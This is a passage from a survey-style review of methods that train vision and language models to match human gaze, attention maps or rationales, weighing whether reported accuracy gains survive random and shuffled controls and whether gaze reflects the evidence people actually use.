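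The blurrier copies help because gradients vary erratically from pixel to pixel, while people mark broad areas. A large gradient just beside a marked pixel counts as a miss in the full-size maps, but in a small, blurrier copy both fall in the same cell. The blurrier copies therefore reward the network for finding the right part of the object, even when the details are wrong.

Fel and colleagues trained four networks this way on ImageNet, adding the explanation loss only for pictures that had a ClickMe map. A vision transformer (ViT) went from 28.7% to 72.6% of the human ceiling in its agreement with people, and its accuracy improved by 4%. Two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, also improved on both measures, while a third, EfficientNetB0, agreed more with people but was hardly more accurate. For some networks, then, this training can overcome the trade-off between accuracy and agreement.

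The agreement scores and the explanation loss are both computed from input gradients, so a better score alone does not show that a network relies on different evidence. But the training changed more than the gradient map. In Fel and colleagues' test with partly revealed pictures, the trained ViT also used the revealed pixels much more as people do, although the loss did not require this.

It is less clear why accuracy rose. The comparison is with networks trained on labels alone, so it cannot separate the effect of human maps from that of any extra constraint on gradients. Fel and colleagues checked that their training schedule without the harmonizer gave the usual accuracy for ResNet50 and VGG16, but they did not check this for the ViT, which benefited most. A gain on ImageNet also does not show that the networks use fewer shortcuts. The test pictures probably contain the same shortcuts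 as the training pictures, so a network that stopped using them should, if anything, score lower.

### Supervising attention weights

In models that use attention, the explanation loss can act directly on the attention weights. *Gaze-VLM* (Pani and Yang, 2025) did this for vision-language models that process video from a head-mounted camera and describe what the wearer is doing, or predict what they will do in the next two seconds. The training videos came with recordings of the wearer's gaze.

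For each frame, Pani and Yang collect the gaze points from the last 200 milliseconds, shift them to follow the movement of the scene, and drop those from frames in which the view was too different. They blur the points into a heatmap and add up the heat in each image patch, which gives a share *H*ᵢ of the gaze for patch *i*. They also insert an extra attention block between the image encoder and the language part of the model. If *A*ᵢ is the block's attention weight on patch *i*, the explanation loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence

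*D*(*A*‖*H*) = Σᵢ *A*ᵢ log(*A*ᵢ/*H*ᵢ),

which is 0 when the two distributions are the same.

The order of *A* and *H* matters. Suppose the wearer's gaze is split evenly between a cup and a hand, with none on the wall. A model that attends only to the cup has a loss of log 2, or 0.69, while one that attends equally to all three has an infinite loss because it attends to the wall, where there is no gaze. Blurring the gaze makes this loss finite in practice, but it is still large. With the order reversed, attending only to the cup gives an infinite loss, and attending equally to all three gives a loss of only 0.41. Pani and Yang's version therefore penalizes attention to places where people did not look more heavily than it penalizes ignoring some of the places where they did.

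After training, the share of the model's ten most-attended patches that lay within the wearer's gaze rose from 42% to 68%, as intended. Pani and Yang scored how close the model's text was in meaning to a reference caption, with 1 as the maximum. The OpenFlamingo model's score rose from 0.653 to 0.751 on predictions and from 0.718 to 0.785 on descriptions. Four other models, one of them a variant of OpenFlamingo, improved by similar amounts, and most of the gain remained on videos from another dataset. In a blind check of 200 outputs from each version, the number that mentioned things not in the video fell from 41 to 28, which is encouraging but could partly be chance.

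The extra attention block might have caused the improvement, so Pani and Yang also trained OpenFlamingo with added attention layers but no gaze. It scored 0.670 on predictions. In a separate experiment, they kept the block but set λ to 0, and the model scored 0.632. These two versions seem to be nearly the same model, yet their scores differ by more than a third of the reported gain. Some of the variation may therefore be noise, although the gaze-trained model still scored well above both.

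Other results suggest that the benefit depends on the form of the gaze signal and on the task. With a single gaze point per frame instead of 200 milliseconds of gaze, the prediction score was 0.651, no better than without gaze. When the model described a single image, the gain was only about 0.01. The reference captions also favour gaze training, because they were written by OpenAI's GPT-4V and human evaluators judged that 74% of a sample closely matched what the wearer was looking at. Gaze therefore indicates which objects the captions are likely to mention. This helps the model describe what the wearer is doing, but the same training might not help, and could even hurt, if someone asked about the rest of the room.

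### Gaze in imitation learning

Imitation learning trains a model to copy an expert's actions, such as a driver's steering and braking, but the model can pick up shortcuts. If the camera shows the dashboard, for example, a driving model can learn to brake whenever the brake indicator is lit, because it was lit every time the driver braked. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) argue that gaze can prevent this, because it shows the driver was watching the traffic light. Their explanation loss compares the activity in a network's last convolutional layer with the expert's gaze.

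Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that misleading cues cannot affect the model's actions if two conditions hold: the expert's gaze does not depend on those cues, and the gaze map contains all the information in the network's internal features. They acknowledge that neither condition holds in practice. Experts sometimes look at distractions, and a map of where a driver looked does not show whether the light was red. The case for the method therefore depends on experiments. They report that their method's improvement over plain imitation was 179% larger than the next best method's in Atari games and 76% larger in simulated driving. These percentages compare gains, so they do not show how well the models played or drove.

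Evidence from real robots is easier to interpret. In *GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), 20 people operated a robot remotely while an eye tracker recorded where they looked on the robot's camera feed. This produced 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks, such as opening a rice cooker or putting a cup on a plate. The researchers trained a model, with and without an explanation loss on its attention weights, to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. This loss uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence in the reverse order from Gaze-VLM, so it mainly discourages the model from ignoring places where the operator looked.

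The researchers tested both versions 100 times on each of 18 tasks. Average success rose from 48.1% to 58.6%, with gains of 3 to 25 percentage points on every task. In half of the trials, they moved objects, changed their appearance or added unfamiliar ones, and the gain was 10 points, about the same as in the standard trials. The confidence intervals cover variation between trials of a trained model, but not variation from retraining it.

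Pani and colleagues also replaced the recorded gaze with other targets on six of the tasks.

| Target for the attention weights | Average success, six tasks |
|---|---|
| Recorded gaze | 73.5% |
| Gaze predicted by another model | 67.2% |
| None (no explanation loss) | 59.5% |
| Centre of the image | 55.5% |
| Equal attention everywhere | 49.5% |

This makes the study more informative than Gaze-VLM. The last two targets lowered success, so training the attention weights toward just any target does not help. Both targets are the same for every image, though, so a stricter control would use real gaze from the wrong demonstration.

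The results are also very sensitive to λ. Average success was 73.5% with λ at 0.001, but fell to 58.0% at 0.01, slightly worse than with no gaze, and to 38.0% at 10. Pani and colleagues do not report choosing λ separately for each target, so the poor targets might do less harm at a lower setting. Even so, the fall at higher settings suggests that the operator's gaze works better as a hint about where the useful evidence is than as something the model should match closely.

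### Hiding what experts did not look at

A different approach keeps the ordinary loss and changes the training images. In *GazeRIB*, Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) blacked out the parts of chest X-rays that experts had not looked at. Five radiologists and three trainee radiologists had each read the same 80 X-rays up to nine times over about three months. For every usable reading, the researchers made a copy of the X-ray that was visible around the fixations and faded to black elsewhere. A typical reading without AI assistance left about a fifth of the image visible. In up to four of the nine readings, the expert saw an AI system's output beside the X-ray, which may have influenced where they looked.

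The researchers first took networks already trained on ImageNet and retrained all their layers on the blacked-out copies to grade lung disease from 0 (normal) to 3 (severe). They then froze everything except the final classifier, which they trained afresh on the 80 original X-rays so that the networks could handle complete images. The 13 training set-ups used the gaze of a single expert, the gaze of one of four panels, or, as a baseline, no gaze. Training seven architectures on each set-up, with ten random seeds each, gave 910 models.

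The main test used 2,897 X-rays from other patients. The researchers also tested the models, without retraining, on two public collections, where the task was to tell normal from abnormal X-rays. For these collections, they measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random abnormal X-ray above a random normal one. The table gives the change from the baseline in percentage points.

| Whose gaze | Blacked-out copies | F1, main test | ROC-AUC, SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA | ROC-AUC, MIMIC-Eye |
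|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert (average of eight) | 680–720 | +1.87 | +0.03 | −1.40 |
| Three trainees | 2,120 | +5.85 | +1.93 | −0.45 |
| Four radiologists, one trainee | 3,541 | +5.33 | +2.39 | −0.58 |
| Five radiologists | 3,565 | +5.39 | +1.96 | −0.95 |
| All eight | 5,685 | +7.47 | +4.24 | +0.75 |

In the main test, gaze from every panel of experts significantly improved F1 from a low baseline of 31.2 out of 100. No single expert's gaze significantly improved F1, although two experts' gaze significantly improved ROC-AUC. Kittisut and colleagues conclude that it matters whether the gaze comes from one expert or several, and that three experts provide most of the benefit of eight.

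But more experts also meant more training images. Kittisut and colleagues point out that the five radiologists supplied 68% more copies than the three trainees and produced a slightly smaller gain. The gain therefore does not grow steadily with the number of copies, but the first increase, from about 700 copies to 2,120, may still have produced most of it, with later increases adding little.

The baseline is a bigger problem, because the networks without gaze kept their ImageNet layers and trained only a final classifier, while the networks with gaze retrained every layer on X-rays. As Kittisut and colleagues acknowledge, the study cannot separate the effect of gaze from the effect of this extra learning. The networks trained with a single expert's gaze also retrained every layer and gained little, which suggests that retraining alone does not explain the improvement, but they had far fewer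 images to learn from. The study had no control with randomly placed masks and no control that retrained every layer on unmasked X-rays, so it does not establish that where the experts looked contributed to the improvement.

The average also hides a difference between architectures. With all eight experts' gaze, the five convolutional networks gained 7.8 to 14.8 points of F1, but the ViT fell from 24.5 to 17.1. Swin, another vision transformer, stayed at about 38 with eight experts and got worse with every smaller group. Kittisut and colleagues suggest that 80 original X-rays are too few for transformers. That would fit the neural harmonizer results, in which the method helped a ViT most when the ViT trained on all of ImageNet.

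On the public collections, all four panels improved ROC-AUC for SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA, but none made a significant difference for MIMIC-Eye, where training on a single expert's gaze made the models worse on average. The radiologist whose gaze gave the largest F1 gain in the main test (3.8 points) gave the worst result of the eight on both public collections. A hospital that chose the expert whose gaze helped most on its own X-rays could therefore end up with a model that does worse elsewhere.

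## Do the gains come from the human signal?

Besides giving a model information about where people looked, an explanation loss adds a second objective that competes with fitting the labels, and it changes the size and spread of the model's gradients or attention weights. It often also means extra training. Any of these can affect accuracy, so a gain is evidence that the human maps help only if it exceeds the gain from the same training with maps that contain no information about the right regions.

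Researchers have used three kinds of maps as controls. Random maps give each region an arbitrary score, reversed maps give high scores to the regions people ignored, and shuffled maps are real human maps paired with the wrong images. Shuffling is the strictest control because it keeps whatever human maps have in common, such as a preference for the centre, and removes only the match between map and image. Kittisut and colleagues ran no such control for their blacked-out X-rays, and neither did Fel and colleagues for the neural harmonizer.

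### Training on the wrong regions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested random and reversed maps on visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering questions about photographs. They used VQA-CPv2, a dataset in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. For example, the usual answer to a colour question might be "white" in training but "red" in the test, so a model that ignores the photograph and answers "white" will do well in training and badly in the test. Two methods, HINT and SCR, had improved test accuracy by 8 to 10 points, supposedly by making models rely on the right parts of the photograph.

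Both methods measure how strongly each region of the photograph affects an answer. The model receives each region *i* as a vector *v*ᵢ, and an answer's sensitivity to that region is the sum of the derivatives of the answer's probability with respect to the entries of *v*ᵢ. HINT penalises the model when these sensitivities rank the regions differently from a human attention map. SCR only divides the regions into important and unimportant, based here on people's written explanations. Its main penalty applies when an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does.

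Shrestha and colleagues applied both methods to UpDn, a standard model, using human, reversed and random scores for the regions. The table shows average accuracy over five runs, in per cent. VQAv2 is the ordinary version of the dataset, in which the usual answers stay the same.

| Extra training | VQA-CPv2, training questions | VQA-CPv2, test questions | VQAv2, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
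| None | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human cues | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| HINT, reversed cues | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| HINT, random cues | 72.0 | 48.1 | 59.5 |
| SCR, human cues | 75.9 | 49.1 | 61.3 |
| SCR, reversed cues | 75.7 | 49.2 | 59.1 |
| SCR, random cues | 70.0 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
| Penalty without cues | 78.0 | 48.9 | 62.6 |

HINT gained about 8 points whether the cues pointed to the right regions, the wrong ones or random ones. Drawing new random scores on every pass through the data made no difference either. The small differences between versions were not statistically significant, and the version with human cues got the same questions right and wrong as the others about 90% of the time.

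Every version did worse than the original model on the training questions (first column), which may explain these results. Shrestha and colleagues argue that the extra losses keep the model from fitting the training answers as closely, so it loses some of what it had learned about which answers are usual. That helps when the usual answers change.

They tested this explanation with a penalty that ignores the image regions and simply discourages the model from giving any answer a high score. For an answer with score *p*, the penalty is −log(1 − *p*). The ordinary loss on a correct answer is −log *p*, so the total is

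−log *p* − log(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *p* = 0.5. The model therefore pays for being more than 50% sure, even when it is right. Applying the penalty to a fixed 1% of the training questions raised test accuracy to 48.9%, slightly above HINT with human cues.

If the models are forgetting usual answers, the same training should lower accuracy when those answers are still correct. It did on VQAv2, where accuracy fell from 64.4% to 61.3% with human cues. Earlier work had found a small gain for HINT on VQAv2, but Shrestha and colleagues could reproduce it only by fine-tuning on the whole training set, rather than just the questions with human maps.

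The human cues had some effect, though they didn't make the models' answers on VQA-CPv2 any better. HINT lost less accuracy on VQAv2 with human cues than with reversed or random ones, although SCR did equally well with random cues. Models trained on human cues also relied on relevant regions a little more often than the controls did. Even so, the most influential region was among the three most relevant for only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's.

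### Better use of the cues

*VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) responded with a method designed to pass the random-cue test. The method adds four objectives to the ordinary loss. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's probabilities for the possible answers for image *x*, *y* the correct answer, and *e* the scores that mark the important regions. Let *x*ₑ be the image with the unimportant regions blanked out, and *x*ᵤ the image with the important ones blanked out.

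The sufficiency objective is the ordinary classification loss on *x*ₑ, so the model must answer correctly from the important regions alone. The uncertainty objective is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between *f*(*x*ᵤ) and equal probabilities for every answer, which trains the model not to favour any answer when given only unimportant regions. The other two objectives apply to the attribution map. Invariance pushes the map's values for unimportant regions towards zero, and alignment rewards similarity between the whole map and *e*. VisFIS therefore trains the model's answers directly as well as its map, whereas HINT and SCR work only through sensitivities.

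Ying and colleagues tested UpDn on three datasets, again making the common answers different in training and test. The table shows out-of-distribution accuracy in per cent.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Labels, with random regions blanked out | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| HINT | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| VisFIS | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS with random cues | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

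VisFIS improved accuracy on all three datasets, but with random cues it did worse than training on labels alone. VisFIS also improved accuracy on ordinary test questions, for example from 51.8% to 54.8% on GQA. Forgetting the usual answers would not produce that gain, so Shrestha and colleagues' explanation for HINT and SCR does not seem to apply here.

However, the drop with random cues exaggerates the value of the real ones, because random cues in VisFIS can harm the model. They may train it to make uncertain predictions when the image shows the object that the question is about. Blanking out random regions while keeping the labels is a fairer baseline, and VisFIS beat it by 4.7 points on CLEVR-XAI, 3.2 on GQA and 1.9 on VQA-HAT.

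The cues also came from different sources. CLEVR-XAI uses computer-generated scenes, and its cues are exact outlines of the objects needed for the answer. GQA's questions were generated from detailed records of what is in each photograph, so its cues also identify the relevant objects. Only VQA-HAT uses human attention maps, which Das and colleagues collected with blurred pictures, and it had the smallest gain. The results are therefore better evidence for training on accurate cues than for training on human attention.

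Ying and colleagues also investigated whether VisFIS works by making attribution maps look more human. Across their models on CLEVR-XAI, accuracy correlated only weakly (0.14) with average plausibility. They then scored about 4 million individual predictions for plausibility and faithfulness. They measured faithfulness by keeping or removing the regions that the map highlighted and checking how the model's confidence changed.

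When the explanations were faithful, accuracy rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible to about 90% for the most plausible. When they were unfaithful, plausibility was almost unrelated to accuracy. This fits the view that models answer correctly when they use the relevant evidence, but it does not prove it, because easy questions, for example, could produce both correct answers and sensible maps.

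The tests of separate objectives support the same conclusion. Alignment on its own raised the rank correlation between the model's map and the cues from 0.29 to 0.37, and accuracy from 36.8% to 41.6%. The cues improved accuracy most in full VisFIS, but its map's correlation with them was only 0.23, lower than that of the model trained on labels alone.

### Problems with the cues and the tests

The earlier null results may also reflect bad data. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, point out that these models receive a detector's list of objects rather than the whole photograph. The detector misses some objects and misidentifies others, and training a model where to look cannot help it use an object the detector missed. In GQA, the lists contained everything needed for only 30% of the training questions and 26% of the out-of-distribution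 test questions.

The usual way of turning human maps or outlines into cues adds further errors. It marks a detected object as important if the object is in the right place, whatever label the detector gives it. On GQA, this marked 5.4 objects per question, but only 2.6 remained after also checking their names and attributes. More than half of the cues were therefore wrong, even in the condition meant to have correct ones.

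To correct this, Reich and Schultz added the missing information to the training data and accepted only cues that matched in both place and content. They also scored the models separately on test questions for which the detector had found everything needed. With the corrected data and tests, VisFIS's out-of-distribution gain rose from 0.9 to 6.3 points, and HINT went from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 1.6.

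These gains are relative to a model trained on the same corrected data without cues. Correcting the data had already raised that model's accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.9% to 62.5%, more than any of the four methods then added. The comparison doesn't include random cues, but it does include the less accurate cues based only on location. VisFIS reached 66.4% with those and 68.8% with the accurate ones, so the content of the cues seems to matter.

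The same corrections did not consistently improve results on VQA-HAT, the dataset with human attention maps. Reich and Schultz could not establish why, but the available annotations for its photographs cover only 80 kinds of object, which makes the corrections less complete, and its questions refer less directly to particular objects. The criticism of the earlier experiments therefore does not settle whether the gains come from the human signal when that signal is human attention.

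The questions in VQA-CPv2 also hardly require a model to use the right image regions. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024), Reich and Schultz found that UpDn answered about 36% of them correctly without relying on the relevant objects, and only 14% correctly while relying on them. High accuracy on this test is therefore poor evidence that a model uses the right regions, and the equal scores that Shrestha and colleagues found do not show that using them is worthless.

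Reich and Schultz built a test that keeps the question but changes the object in the model's input, for example from a cat to a dog, so that the correct answer changes too. On this test, UpDn answered only 3.7% of the questions correctly without relying on the relevant objects. Its overall accuracy was 16% after ordinary training and 64% after training on data with the missing information filled in. Repeating the comparison of human, reversed and random signals on a test like this would be more informative than the original comparison.

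### Does a better map mean better generalisation?

Even when cues help, developers need to know whether a model's map predicts how well it will do on new data. Ying and colleagues computed three scores for 100 models on ordinary test questions and tried to use them to predict each model's out-of-distribution accuracy. The scores are meant to show that a model is right for the right reasons. They measure its accuracy when it sees only the important regions, how often its answer stays the same when the unimportant regions change, and how unsure it becomes when the important regions are missing.

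Predictions based on ordinary accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with out-of-distribution accuracy. Adding the three scores lowered this slightly to 0.852, presumably because the extra variables fitted noise in the models used to make the prediction. On their own, the scores reached only 0.33, 0.16 and 0.02. Adding measures of how plausible and faithful the explanations were did not help either. These scores would not have helped a developer who already knew a model's ordinary accuracy to predict how well it would perform with changed answers.

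Medical images give a similar result. In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021) started by assuming that if a model generalises well, its saliency map should highlight the right anatomy. They first tried an artificial task in which a network had to tell whether a picture contained one cross or two. In training, a small box always appeared in the bottom left corner of pictures with one cross and in the bottom right corner of pictures with two. In the test, they swapped the corners.

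A network trained on labels alone learned to rely on the box and got every test picture wrong, with a ROC-AUC of 0, where guessing would give 0.5. Several methods that used outlines of the crosses prevented this, and the networks that generalised better usually had better-placed maps too. In the one exception, networks trained on pictures scrambled outside the outlines learned to count crosses, but their maps still highlighted the box.

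The researchers then built two chest X-ray tasks with similar shortcuts. The first was to detect an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the X-rays of sick patients came from one collection and 10% from another, and in the test the proportions were reversed. The mask was just a circle that excluded the edges of the image. The second task was to detect pneumonia, which was similarly linked to the direction from which the X-ray was taken. Its masks were boxes around the signs of pneumonia. The overlap in the table is the area shared by the mask and the most influential pixels, divided by the total area they cover.

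| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Scrambled outside the mask | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Same internal activity with and without scrambling | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Penalty on the gradient of the difference between the two outputs | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

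Most of the methods improved AUC, but not always by moving the saliency map toward the region humans marked. In the heart task, scrambling the image outside that region gave the best AUC but slightly worse overlap between the map and the region than training on labels alone. In the pneumonia task, the network with the best AUC had worse overlap than the baseline, and the network with the best overlap did no better than guessing. Viviano and colleagues found the same weak relationship between AUC and overlap when they compared individual training runs and when they used other attribution methods.

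A likely reason is that the shortcut in the artificial task was confined to a corner, so a map could reveal it. Differences between hospitals or camera positions can affect the whole image, including the part inside the mask. A network could attend to the lungs and still respond to the brightness typical of one hospital. Viviano and colleagues also note that a filter learned inside the mask may respond to similar patterns outside it, which would make a sound model's map look wrong.

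The masks helped only when the data shifted between training and test. Without the shortcut, the label-trained networks had an AUC of 0.93 for the heart and 0.76 for pneumonia. The masks did not meaningfully improve these figures, and the method that matched internal activity lowered them to 0.63 and 0.60.

The gains under shift may also be overstated, because Viviano and colleagues chose their settings using validation data with the same reversed link as the test data. A hospital would not usually have such data in advance. The researchers did not try random masks, so the study is stronger evidence about the use of maps for diagnosis than about the value of experts' marks. They also caution that their samples were small and their shifts large.

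### Correct gaze against shuffled gaze

Two 2026 studies compared correct attention maps with shuffled ones, and both found that correct maps made models agree more with people but not more accurate. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (Knights, 2026) fine-tuned a vision transformer on attention maps for 10,000 photographs, made from mouse movements that approximate gaze. Training changed only the layers that compute and apply attention. One part of the loss compared the model's attention, combined across all layers, with the human map, and another kept the model's final internal representation close to the original model's. A control model was trained the same way, except that each photograph was paired with a different photograph's map.

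The model trained on correct maps agreed with people better than both the original model and the control on all five measures that Knights used. People gave more attention to small objects than to large ones, by 0.030 on Knights's density scale. The model trained on correct maps also favoured small objects, by 0.009, while the original slightly favoured large ones (−0.007) and the control had no clear preference. The preference for people and animals over inanimate things was 0.077 in people and 0.021 in the original model. It rose to 0.029 with correct maps and 0.025 with shuffled ones, so about half of the increase with correct maps did not depend on matching the maps to the images.

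Accuracy stayed level on ordinary photographs, distorted ones, and photographs with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds. For the ordinary photographs, the results were 222 times as probable if the original and tuned models were equally accurate as if they were not. Knights describes this as human-like attention without a loss of accuracy. But the training was designed to keep the model's final representation close to the original, and it left the classifier unchanged, so accuracy had little room to change in either direction. The study shows that a model's attention can become more human-like while its answers stay about as good, but it provides less evidence about whether human attention could improve them.

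A similar procedure failed on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%, and the correlation with human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11. Knights suggests that a transformer's attention can be adjusted separately from what the model has learned about objects, while a convolutional network has no separate attention to adjust. But the ResNet-50 procedure also used a different attribution method, trained different layers and weighted the explanation loss differently, and it had no shuffled control. The procedure itself may be at fault, since it failed even to increase agreement with the human maps. The neural harmonizer did improve both agreement and accuracy for a ResNet-50.

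In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested a newer kind of model, which writes out its reasoning about an image and gives the location of the evidence for each step. They recorded people's gaze in 7,109 trials of reading charts, counting objects and searching pictures. They then gave a large model the image, the question and the list of fixations, and had it write examples of reasoning. They trained a smaller vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to imitate these examples, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning, which used no gaze and rewarded the model almost entirely for correct answers.

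The researchers measured agreement in bits per fixation. A score of 1 means that the model's map makes people's fixations twice as probable, on average, as a uniform map does. Agreement between two halves of the human data was 1.97.

| Use of gaze in the examples | Accuracy | Agreement | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Agreement after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 0.71 | 68.8% | 0.99 |
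| A step for every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 | 65.3% | 1.03 |
| A step for every fixation, shuffled | 55.8% | 0.01 | not given | not given |
| Fixations as suggestions | 65.3% | 0.84 | 68.8% | 1.15 |

When the large model had to write a step for every fixation, shuffling the fixations removed nearly all its agreement with people but did not change its accuracy. Both versions were far less accurate than the one without gaze. People often look back at things they have already seen, and a model trained to explain every look tended to re-examine the image repeatedly, which confused its reasoning.

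Gaze worked better when the large model could skip fixations and add other locations. Accuracy was then 1.1 points higher than after training without gaze, but this advantage disappeared after reinforcement learning. The locations given in the reasoning steps were still on or near the right object more often, 84.1% of the time compared with 79.8% without gaze, according to another AI model whose ratings mostly agreed with those of two human raters. That could make the reasoning easier for a person to check. But Sarch and colleagues did not shuffle the gaze in this version, so other suggested locations might have had a similar effect.

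### Which claims survive

The strictest control, shuffling gaze across images, supports the claim that human maps can make a model's attention more human-like. In both studies that used it, agreement with human attention depended on pairing each map with the right image.

Training on human attention does not improve accuracy as a general rule. The gains of HINT and SCR on VQA-CPv2 came from something other than the cues, and in the study by Sarch and colleagues, correct gaze led to no higher accuracy than shuffled gaze. There is more support for the narrower claim that cues can improve accuracy when they reliably mark the evidence the task requires. VisFIS is one example, and the robot experiments by Pani and colleagues are another. In those experiments, recorded gaze beat every other target on all six tasks, though there was no shuffled-gaze control. Gaze predicted by another model produced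 about 55% of the improvement, so much of the benefit did not require recording where the robot's operator looked.

Experiments on text also provide some support. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) trained language models to write a reason along with each answer, using either correct reasons or reasons shuffled so that they no longer explained their examples. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, training on shuffled reasons left the model more vulnerable to misleading patterns than training on correct ones.

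The claim with the least support is that models with more human-looking maps generalise better. This held in the artificial task, where the shortcut had a fixed place in the picture, but not in the X-ray tasks. To find out whether training on human maps has stopped a model from using a shortcut, developers should test it on data in which the shortcut no longer works.

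## Does human attention show how people reach a decision?

An explanation loss treats a human attention map as a record of the evidence behind a person's answer. But an eye tracker measures only where the eyes point, and an annotator's highlights show only what the annotator thought worth marking. Either can differ from the evidence the person used, so a model could match the map perfectly without reasoning as people do.

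### Looking without seeing

Experts can look straight at something and fail to notice it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment by Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), who asked 24 experienced radiologists to search five CT scans for lung nodules, small lumps that can be a sign of cancer. Each scan was a stack of 100 to 500 images and contained about ten nodules. In the last scan, the researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. The gorilla faded in and out over five images, and 20 of the 24 radiologists did not report it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

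A gaze heatmap would highlight the gorilla for those 12 people, although the gorilla had no effect on their reports. Some of the highlighting might come from people looking at a real nodule close to the gorilla. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, found five radiology studies of this kind. Perhaps the radiologists were right to ignore the gorilla, since it was irrelevant to the diagnosis, but in some of these studies the unexpected object was medically important, such as a large breast mass. If a radiologist looks at a mass, misses it and records the scan as normal, training on both the gaze and the label would teach a model to attend to the mass and still call the scan normal.

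Even when people see what they look at, it may be unclear why they are looking there. In *Interpreting Radiologist's Intention from Eye Movements in Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, Pham, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to infer which finding a radiologist was looking for at each fixation. They considered three accounts of how radiologists search. Radiologists may work through a mental checklist, so that each fixation serves the finding they are checking. They may instead look around and report whatever they come across, so every fixation before they mention a finding may have contributed to it. Or they may scan the whole image for about a second and then start on the checklist.

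Pham and colleagues labelled the same recordings according to each of the three accounts and trained a model to predict the labels. Its F1 score was between 67% and 72% for each, so the gaze data fit all three about equally well and cannot show which is right. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can observe intentions in gaze data and that some fixations may have no specific diagnostic purpose.

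### Seeing without looking

People also use information from places they do not look at. With covert attention, a person attends to one spot while their eyes rest on another. For example, a driver may watch the road ahead while keeping track of a cyclist at the edge of view, but an eye tracker would record only the road. Peripheral vision, which covers everything outside the small central area where people see sharply, is blurry but can be enough to recognise a scene. *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues, 2023) reviews evidence that people grasp what kind of scene they are looking at, such as a birthday party, without moving their eyes. They rely partly on the overall layout and colours, so recognising a desert may not depend on any particular patch of sand.

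A gaze map gives little or no weight to these surroundings, even if the person's answer depended on them. An explanation loss that penalises attention outside the fixated areas may therefore teach a model to ignore context that people use.

Pham and colleagues' model received a coarse version of the whole X-ray and fine detail from each fixated spot. Its F1 score fell by 4.8 to 6.7 points without the coarse version and by about 12 points without the fine detail. This is only weak evidence that radiologists use what surrounds a fixation, because the whole X-ray also shows what is wrong with the patient, which would help a model predict what the radiologist was about to report.

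### Marked words and the words a model needs

Human rationales avoid some of these problems, because annotators choose what to mark. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tested whether the marked words contain what a text classifier needs. They used two measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives its prediction when it reads the full text, *p*ₘ the probability when it reads only the marked words, and *p*ᵣ the probability when it reads only the rest. Then

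sufficiency = 1 − max(0, *p* − *p*ₘ)

comprehensiveness = max(0, *p* − *p*ᵣ).

Sufficiency is high if the marked words alone support the prediction. Comprehensiveness is high if the model needs them.

Suppose a review reads "The plot is dull and the jokes fall flat", and the annotator marks only "dull". A model gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 for the full sentence, 0.90 for "dull" alone and 0.85 for the remaining words. Sufficiency is 0.95 and comprehensiveness is 0.10. The word "dull" is enough for the prediction but hardly necessary, because the remark about the jokes also makes the review negative.

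Carton and colleagues applied the measures to six datasets, including film reviews, personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, and claims to check against an article. Human rationales did not always score well. For RoBERTa, the most accurate of the four models, average comprehensiveness was only about 0.3 to 0.5. Sufficiency was higher, for example 0.85 on a reading-comprehension task, but the two scales are not comparable. A model that tends to predict one label can score well on sufficiency even when it is given no words. For example, an annotator marked nothing in one harmless comment because it contained no attack, and sufficiency was still 0.971.

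Low scores can result from incomplete annotations or from something the model has not learned. One annotator, checking the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, marked the release date but not the album's title in the sentence before, and sufficiency was 0.005. Another marked only one of two insults in a comment, so comprehensiveness was 0.001. In a third case, an annotator marked "sits" and "laying" to show that two descriptions of a man contradict each other, but the model had not learned this contrast, and sufficiency was 0.002.

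Neither measure tests whether the annotators relied on the marked words. But the missing marks matter for training, because an explanation loss that treats all unmarked words as irrelevant would penalise a model for using the second insult. The risk depends partly on the instructions. The film-review annotators were not asked to find all the evidence and marked only about 11% of the words. Ross and colleagues avoid this problem by having annotators mark what is irrelevant.

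### Mistaken reports of reasons

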